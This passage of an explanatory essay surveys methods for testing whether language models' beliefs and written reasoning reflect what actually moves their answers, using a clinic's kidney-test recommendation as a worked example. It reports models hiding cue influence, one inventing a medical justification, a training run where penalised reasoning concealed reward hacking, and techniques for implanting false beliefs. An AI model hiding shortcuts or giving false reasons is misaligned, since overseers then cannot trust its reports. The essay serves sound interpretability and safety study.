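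The swap shows that Haiku used a representation of Texas to reach "Austin", but it doesn't settle whether Haiku believed that Dallas is in Texas. A model would answer "Sacramento" during the swap if it now placed Dallas in California, but also if it no longer took Dallas into account and was answering a question about California. Asking during the same swap which state Dallas is in, or whether someone who lives in Dallas can vote for the governor of California, would help distinguish the two cases.

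### Features that belong to a substitute

The "Texas" features belong to a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, not to Haiku itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe this network in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using features that are rarely active. Replacing those blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret than the original.

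The replacement is imperfect. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For Haiku, the transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the missing part as unexplained "error" terms, which makes the outputs match exactly but doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms match. When they suppressed features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs implied. One layer after an edit, the replacement's response was close to the original's, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

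The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed and don't explain it. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the "B" to a feature marking that option as correct, but didn't show how the model identified it as correct, because that step depended on attention. A graph for the clinic's question might well have the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

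Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku rather than the substitute. If a graph misdescribed Haiku, the effects it predicted would usually fail to appear. They add that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features Lindsey and colleagues edited came from the transcoder.

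A transcoder can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes a logical function in several known steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with direct links from input to output, and common training penalties encouraged this. This error hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for the Texas step. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", which they took as a shortcut working alongside the two-step route. This error would produce such arrows, so they are weak evidence that Haiku had a shortcut.

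### Two answers in competition

Researchers can also find a state to edit without a transcoder. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to follow two rival answers while a model reasoned. For example, they told the model that the capital of France is New York, asked it for the capital of France, and let it reason in writing before giving a final answer.

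They put the activation from each position and layer of the reasoning in place of the "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". An activation $x_{i,l}$ scores 1 for Paris if "Paris" appears in any of several continuations, and 0 otherwise. The Belief Dominance of an answer $b$ is the average of these scores $\psi$ over all $n$ positions and $L$ layers:

$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\psi(x_{i,l},\, b)$$

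If 22 of 40 activations yield "Paris" and 6 yield "New York", the scores are 0.55 and 0.15, a difference of 0.40. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only a quarter of the layers and only the positions where at least one of the answers appeared. The table gives the median difference over 300 factual questions and uses the France question as the example. A positive difference means the true answer scored higher.

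| Text that comes with the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city." | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| "The capital of France is New York." | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, credited to Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
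| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A false claim shifted the balance much more than a neutral mention of New York did, and a claim from an encyclopedia shifted it more than one from Reddit. The difference in dominance predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 72.8% for counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning and 73.6% for the logit lens.

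At every tenth token of the reasoning, the intervention added an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task. This is a weak test, because a shift of any size counts and chance would give 50%. With a slightly stronger intervention, the final answer flipped in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for random noise of the same size and 6.5% for an activation unrelated to either answer. When the model was forced to repeat its original reasoning word for word, 19% of the answers still flipped.

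So the edited states did affect the answers, though usually not enough to reverse them. It's less clear that these states were beliefs in the sense used here. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Even "not Paris" counts towards Paris, although such cases were rare. The table also shows that, in both models, New York gained most from the instruction to treat the user as authoritative, which is no evidence about France. A person who followed that instruction would say "New York" without believing it. Belief Dominance therefore seems to track which answer the model is preparing to give at least as much as which one it takes to be true.

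### Implanting a belief by training

Researchers can also train a copy of the model to hold a belief and see how its answers change, rather than editing activations during a run. Hase and colleagues tried a crude version in 2021, and the effects on other answers looked random. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used much richer training material and tested what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge.

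They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts were of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What it has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
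| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. The simplest was a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and kept the best. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new object, such as cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

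**Generality.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should take it into account when it estimates how much bakeries spend on maintaining their ovens. Prompted models and document-trained models both did this consistently, except that egregious facts had less effect on practical tasks. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply their beliefs this way.

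Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the questions were direct, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact. For one egregious fact, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. The implanted belief usually began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models held a false fact. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Document-trained models held egregiously false facts less firmly. The model that used the inverse cube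 law to solve physics problems, when asked to criticize a text about the law, correctly called it false.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason critically for up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on six implanted facts. In one example, the model mentioned that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

**Representation.** A truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions generally classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most egregious implanted facts. It did so for both prompted and document-trained models. Because the prompted models, unlike the document-trained ones, stopped asserting the implanted claims under pressure, passing an ordinary truth probe is poor evidence of a deep belief.

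A harder test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained probes to pick out the implanted falsehoods, then tested each probe on a fact it hadn't seen. The probes missed every falsehood implanted through documents about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the other falsehoods. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents expressed surprise more often than ordinary text does, and a probe can detect that.

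The results for events after the training data ended are less impressive than they look. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and in the false version the event hadn't happened. Even the original model often gave answers that fit the false version.

The most useful control was to tell a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The model scored well on direct questions, but poorly when also told to scrutinize its own reasoning. Document-trained models scored much better under that scrutiny, so they weren't merely pretending in that sense.

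The clinic could use this method to test whether age affects the recommendation through a belief about risk or through a habit of testing old people. It could train one copy of the model on documents that assume kidney disease is no more common at 71 than at 41, and another on as many documents about some true fact about kidneys. If the belief is responsible, the first copy should recommend the test less often for the 71-year-old, and the second should hardly change. If the habit is responsible, neither should change much. The documents would have to avoid mentioning who gets tested, or they might change the habit directly. The claim is also so clearly false that it might be hard to implant. In Slocum and colleagues' data, how likely the original model rated a false claim to be accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well different claims were implanted, on most measures.

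### Facts placed in the prompt

Document finetuning requires a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, and before each document they put the tag containing the fact it was about. They then tested the model on facts that weren't in the training documents.

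The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The gains carried over to questions that needed several steps of inference. On these, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained on one specific fact, except for events after the training data ended. The trained model was weaker when the user pushed back.

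The rise from 0.09 to 0.86 exaggerates how much more willing the model became to act on false facts. When the original model acted on a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source, which counted as a failure. In a smaller comparison on 80 facts, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. So the training partly taught the model to stop citing the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts after similar training, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

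Citing a source is also an imperfect sign of disbelief. A doctor who says "according to the textbook" usually believes the textbook. Conversely, one response that counted as belief included the words "as per the given account" in its reasoning, which is how someone might talk about a claim they were only going along with. (The question itself had asked for an answer "based on this account".)

Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked inside the model, using the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" surfaced in the middle layers while the model answered. A false fact in the tag produced a strong signal in the original model, but in the trained model the signal was about as weak as for a true fact. This is evidence against the idea that the trained model represents the fact as false while answering in line with the tag. It doesn't rule out supposition,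 since someone can work out what would follow from a claim without constantly thinking that it's false. The signal was also weaker for statements inside the tag than for the same statements elsewhere in the system prompt, so the model may have learned to treat whatever the tag contains in a special way.

They also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, matching single-fact training on some tests. But it trained the model on nearly the same thing they were measuring, and they warn that the model may have learned to avoid mentioning the tag while believing the fact no more than before.

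### Belief, plan, instruction or habit

An intervention changes whatever the edited state encodes, which may not be a belief. The rabbit-to-mouse edit, for example, changed the model's plan to end the line with "rabbit", not a belief that the line ended that way. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in the Haiku model, where steering the features for the planned rhyme affected the last word only when they steered at the line break.

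A habit can also work alongside a belief. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained on invented documents, from which it had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, favour recipes with chocolate. It had also been trained to put chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". According to the attribution graph, features representing the reward models' supposed preferences contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that respond to recipes in general contributed more, as one would expect of a trained habit. Yet suppressing the preference features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can therefore change an answer by removing a minor cause, and an explanation that included only that cause would omit the larger one.

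A researcher can tell these possibilities apart in the clinic's case by repeating the edit while asking the model other questions about the same patient. Suppose the edit stopped the model from recommending the test. The table shows what else should happen, depending on what the edit changed. Ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease, so a model that believes the patient is healthy should be more likely to call ibuprofen safe.

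| What the edit changed | Stated probability of disease | Takes a bet that he is healthy | Calls ibuprofen safe for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief that he is ill | Falls | More often | More often |
| An instruction or habit about ordering tests | No change | No change | No change |
| A tendency to answer "no" | No change | Less often | Less often |
| A supposition that he is healthy | Falls, but recovers when the model is asked what it really thinks | More often, with the same recovery | More often, with the same recovery |

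Asking about the test with different thresholds wouldn't distinguish a low degree of belief from a general reluctance to test. In the formula for the kidney question, more reluctance (a lower $\alpha$) affects decisions in exactly the same way as a lower degree of belief, whatever the threshold. The researcher needs questions on which the two have different effects, such as a bet that pays if the patient is healthy.

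Supposition is the hardest explanation in the table to test, because a model told to say what it really thinks could respond by adopting another pretence. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 3.3 70B stops pretending under scrutiny, but a more capable model might keep pretending for longer. Supposition becomes less likely if the edit keeps its effect through repeated challenges and on questions the researcher hadn't thought of when choosing the edit.

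## Checking whether the written reasoning omits what moved the answer

Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, which the clinic probably doesn't have. But the clinic may well have the reasoning the model writes before it answers. One way to check that reasoning is to add something to the prompt that might sway the answer, confirm that it did, and see whether the reasoning mentions it.

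### The cue test

A cue is information added to a prompt to push the model towards an answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The test has four steps.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that names a different option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the option the cue named.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run and record whether it acknowledges the cue's influence.

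The score is the share of kept cases in which the written reasoning mentions what moved the answer. Researchers usually call it "faithfulness", although it measures only one way an explanation can be unfaithful.

Suppose the clinic tries this on 500 exam questions. The model switches to the cued option on 120 of them, and its reasoning acknowledges the cue in 60 of those, so the score is 50%. But models sometimes change their answers by chance. To estimate how often, the clinic asks all 500 questions again *without* the cue, and the model switches to the option the cue would have named on 20 of them. The cue therefore probably caused only about 100 of the 120 switches. A corrected score is

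$$\frac{A - aE}{N - E}$$

where $N$ is the number of switches with the cue (120), $E$ is the number expected by chance (20), $A$ is the number of acknowledgements (60), and $a$ is the share of chance switches in which the reasoning credits the cue anyway. If $a$ is 0, the corrected score is 60%. If $a$ is 1, it is 40%. Nobody can tell which switches happened by chance, so the clinic should report the range, though the upper end is more likely if the model rarely credits a cue that had no effect.

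The test also says nothing about cues that agree with the model's original answer, since the third step throws those cases out.

### Early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention the features.

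The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. A bias the model doesn't name can still work through the reasoning, by changing which arguments the model writes down, so the results may not refute this picture even though the answers depended on something the reasoning left out.

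In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran cue tests on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space. Both models are now old, and two are too few to show whether reasoning models in general behave this way.

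### Twelve models and six cues

Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 exam questions, using six cues that each pointed to a wrong answer and were modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach its answer, which is a stricter standard than whether it mentioned the cue. By that standard, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall rate was 69.7%, although a different grading method gave 82.6%.

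| What the cue told the model | Cases where the model switched to the cued answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from a key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

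The sixth cue added no text. It reordered the options so that the target always came first, and it produced only 186 switches.

Young ran each question only once without a cue and so couldn't measure chance switches directly, but that small number helps estimate them. Young used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, which doesn't guarantee identical answers. Reordering the options produced only 186 switches, whatever their cause, so chance alone probably produced no more than about that many for each of the other cues. That many would hardly affect the result for the strongest cue. For the cue about an earlier conversation, up to 186 of the 650 switches could have been accidental. If none of those mentioned the cue, the corrected rate would be about 50% instead of 35.5%, still the lowest of the five but by a smaller margin.

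Models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that involved social pressure. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, and that admitting they deferred to an expert conflicts with their training to reason independently. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The clinic should worry more about social cues than about stolen answer keys, because medical records contain many opinions from other people and hardly ever contain answer keys. It should also worry about cues that point to the right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

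Young attributes the differences between models more to training than to size. The evidence against size is reasonable. The number of parameters a model uses for each token accounted for only 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates, and two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Models with longer reasoning didn't tend to have higher acknowledgement rates either.

The evidence that training explains the difference is much thinner. Young lists the most and the least open of the 12 models under the same training method, reinforcement learning, so the broad type of training can't explain the gap between them. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, newer models did better than older ones (89.9% against 74.8%, and 68.3% against 56.3%), but those pairs differ in many ways besides training. Something about how developers build these models probably matters a lot, but we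 can't tell what it is from this study.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A cue test's score therefore depends on the cues and the grader as well as the model, so the clinic can't simply apply a model's published "faithfulness" score to kidney patients.

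### Thinking and the visible answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking and then an answer, and many users see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same 12 models followed a cue in 10,506 cases. Young searched the thinking and the answer separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| | Visible answer mentions the cue | Visible answer doesn't |
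|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mentions the cue** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking therefore contained some trace of the cue in 88% of cases, and the visible answer did in 33%. The models differed widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue in its thinking but not in its visible answer in 19.6% of cases, and Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned a cue.

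Word searches miss paraphrases, as Young notes, but they can also match words that have nothing to do with the cue. The list for the earlier-conversation cue included "consistent", and the list for the metadata cue included "source". Both words could easily turn up in several thousand words of thinking about a science question, so the 88% may be too high.

A model can also mention a cue without acknowledging its influence, for example by writing "the professor says C, but let me work it out myself" and then arriving at C. When models followed the professor, 97.6% of cases contained a relevant word somewhere, but the judge in Young's other study accepted only 53.9% as relying on the professor.

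Much of the gap between the two texts is less worrying than it sounds. The models that omitted the most usually gave just a letter as their visible answer. An answer of "C" leaves out the cue along with every other reason, so it doesn't give the reader a false one.

In a worse case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about urinary infections and catheters in diabetic patients. In its thinking, it noted a good medical reason for option B. In its visible answer, it argued for the cued option, D, on the grounds that diluted urine leaves fewer minerals to encrust a catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the thinking. A doctor reading the visible answer would have learned nothing about why the model chose D, and might have been persuaded by the physiological argument.

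If the clinic can get the model's thinking, it should read it, but the thinking won't reveal everything that influenced the answer. In 11.8% of cases, neither the thinking nor the answer contained a relevant word. Detecting the influence in those cases would take something like the probes that picked up evidence a forecasting model hadn't mentioned.

### Incomplete or false

Suppose the invented patient's referral letter says that a specialist expects kidney disease, and the model recommends the test only when the letter is included. Here are four things its reasoning might contain.

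| Reasoning | What is wrong with it | Result of the cue test |
|---|---|---|
| "The specialist expects kidney disease, so test him." | Nothing | Pass |
| "His age raises the risk, so test him." (His age did contribute.) | It leaves out the letter | Fail |
| "His blood pressure is high, so test him." (It made no difference.) | It leaves out the letter and gives a false reason | Fail |
| "I set the letter aside and relied on his age." | It denies the letter's influence | Fail, unless the grader only looks for a mention |

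Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests fail to distinguish the second row from the third. An explanation that doesn't mention a cue is incomplete, but everything it does say may still be true.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to show that many omissions are of this milder kind. They first ran a standard cue test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful for every combination of model, cue and question set. They then sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that followed the cue would mention it. With the professor cue, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Increasing $k$ made little difference with the metadata cue or a cue that marked the suggested answer with black squares.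 They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor cue is incompleteness, and that the increase with $k$ is evidence against the view that the models mention cues only at random.

The curve doesn't support this, because the chance of at least one mention in $k$ tries goes up with $k$ whenever a model mentions the cue at all. If every response had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 90%. With a 0.1% chance per response, as there might be for the black squares, it would be only 1.6%, and the curve would look flat. So the different curves may just reflect different rates of mentioning each cue. The automatic grader adds to the problem, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real according to the researchers' own reading, and each extra response is another chance for it to report a false one.

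The clinic also reads one explanation, not sixteen. If 13.4% of responses mention the decisive influence, it will usually get one that doesn't.

Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written with the cue present, but which didn't mention the cue, and gave it back to the model with the original question and no cue. For the three small models under the professor cue, this reliably raised the probability of the cued answer. The cue had therefore worked partly through the reasoning, which the model hadn't simply added after settling on an answer. The simple reading of the results from Turpin and colleagues overlooks this. But reasoning that affects the answer can still be a poor explanation of it. If the specialist's letter makes the model look for reasons to test, and those reasons lead it to recommend the test, a doctor who reads them still won't know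 that the letter prompted the search.

A defender of the cue test can also reply that the omission is never small, because the third step keeps only cases in which the cue *changed the answer*. "His age raises the risk" might name a real influence and still omit a much bigger one.

How much this matters depends on how readers use the reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. If readers treat the reasoning as a full account, a true but incomplete reason can mislead them as much as a false one. The clinic wants to know what its recommendation depended on, so the cue test is useful to it even though, as Zaman and Srivastava rightly say, a failed test doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false.

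Incomplete reasoning may be good enough for other purposes, such as watching for elaborate misbehaviour. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative despite being "unfaithful" by these tests, and Young sees the traces in the models' thinking as support for that view. One reason to expect this is that a model can easily follow the usual cues, such as "The professor thinks C", without writing anything down. An influence that takes several steps to work out, such as a plan to get past a security check, is harder to act on without writing some of the steps, at least when the model can't do them all internally.

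This defence is least useful for the clinic. A patient's age, a specialist's opinion and the tone of a referral letter are easy for a model to use, so it can leave them out of its written reasoning.

### When training punishes the admission

Models might also learn to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it earns reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

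*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report on a training run with a penalty that took the model's reasoning into account. During training, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

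Suppose that the model originally took shortcuts in 100 of every 1,000 solutions, and that the 26% rise in signs reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions with clean reasoning | 911 | 920 |

A reader who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, while the number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

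The same thing could happen even when a developer means well. Suppose a developer doesn't want a medical model to discriminate by age, and penalizes it whenever its reasoning cites a patient's age as grounds for a decision. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by no longer using age or by still using it without writing about it. For this reason, Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't normally penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

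### What clean reasoning is worth

A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is some evidence that the influence was absent. How much depends on how often the model would have mentioned it. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 30% chance that the specialist's letter decided the recommendation, and then finds no mention of the letter in the reasoning. Assume also that the model never credits a letter that had no effect. If the model acknowledges such influences 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 4%. If it acknowledges them 40% of the time, the chance falls only to about 20%. Those two rates are close to the highest and lowest in Young's study, so the same omission can be much stronger evidence from one model than from another.

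The clinic could estimate the rate for its own model by adding specialists' opinions to some records and removing them from others, running each version several times to allow for chance. It should also ask the developer whether it ever graded the written reasoning during training, because a model trained to produce clean reasoning will tend to produce it regardless of what influenced the answer. If the clinic already suspects a particular influence, such as the letter, it can edit the record and rerun the question, as it did with the patient's age.

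## Checking whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model could correctly write that the patient's age matters and still have chosen the test before it wrote any reasoning. The reasoning can therefore mention what influenced the answer even if the model didn't use the reasoning to reach it. To check whether the model used the reasoning, researchers change it and keep the original question the same.

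### Five ways to change the reasoning

Four of the usual tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Researchers still use them, for example to compare languages in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026). A fifth test inserts a new thought into the written reasoning.

Suppose the model wrote this about the invented patient: "He is 71, and kidney disease is common at that age. His blood pressure is also high. The chance of disease is well over one third, so test him."

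| Change | What the model receives | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The first sentence, then a request for an answer | Something in the missing text mattered | The answer was already settled, or the model could work out the rest without writing it |
| Insert an error | "Kidney disease is rare at that age", after which the model writes the rest | The model relied on that sentence | The model ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
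| Paraphrase | The same points in other words | The exact wording mattered, perhaps as a hidden code | The wording carried nothing essential |
| Replace with filler | A row of dots | The model needed the content | It needed only the question, or the extra time to compute |
| Insert a thought | "I should avoid ordering tests", placed at the start | Text in the reasoning can drive the answer | The model overrode the thought |

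A changed answer is usually easier to interpret than an unchanged one, as with edits to activations.

### What the first tests found

Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer at each cut. Their score, the "area over the curve", is roughly the share of these early answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the cuts. The score was 0.44 for algebra problems and 0.02 for easy school science, where the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. The eight sets ranked in almost the same order when they inserted errors into the reasoning instead of cutting it off.

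Written reasoning can change a model's answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by one percentage point, but that set had the second-highest score, 0.26, for how much the answers depended on the reasoning.

Replacing the reasoning with dots made answers no more accurate than leaving it out, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So Lanham and colleagues found no sign that the model benefited from extra computing time alone, or from information hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. This makes sense if the larger model could more often answer correctly without reasoning. These models are now very old, and current ones may well make better use of dots.

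The error test can mislead when the written reasoning states the answer, because the model may simply copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting errors in the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the line stating the answer and kept all the working, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the first result was weak evidence of where the important calculations were.

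Garcia also gave models correct working that ended with a wrong stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63 to 100% of the time, while one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. The problem is therefore worst for small models, which researchers often use because they are cheap. It affects Lanham and colleagues' version of the test less, because their model rewrote everything after the error, including the stated answer. Garcia recommends testing errors at every position, noting where the answer appears, and checking how often the model is right without any reasoning. If the model is nearly always right from the question alone, its resistance to errors shows little about how it uses reasoning.

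### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues tracked when a model's final answer became readable as the model reasoned. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU covers exam questions in 57 subjects, many of which mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

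They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning. The first applied an attention probe to the activations up to that point. The second forced an answer by cutting off the reasoning, inserting the end-of-thinking marker and the opening of an answer, and comparing the probabilities of the four letters. The third gave only the text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the option the original model seemed likely to choose or replied "N/A".

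On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the reader was. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

They measure this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improve. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, take the difference between the slopes in each 5% of the reasoning, and average the differences. In this invented example, the curves are straight lines and each slope is the gain in accuracy over the whole reasoning.

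| Questions | Probe accuracy, start to end | Reader accuracy, start to end | Slopes | Performativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.15 and 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Hard | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

For DeepSeek-R1, performativity was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. Using forced answers instead of the probe gave a similar pattern.

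A score near zero doesn't rule out a steady lead for the probe. In the second row of the example, the probe stays 0.30 ahead of the reader, but the score is zero because both improve at the same rate. So DeepSeek-R1's score of 0.012 means that the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate as the reasoning went on, and the probe may still have been ahead throughout.

The size of the gap also depends on the reader, which had to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option. A reader allowed to answer on weaker evidence would probably have found the answer earlier. The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the measure can't detect. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis may still go through the alternatives without pretending to be unsure.

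Larger models seemed more performative. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe for DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, was accurate early on. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were hard to tell apart. This broadly agrees with the result from 2023, although the small models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in architecture and training as well as size.

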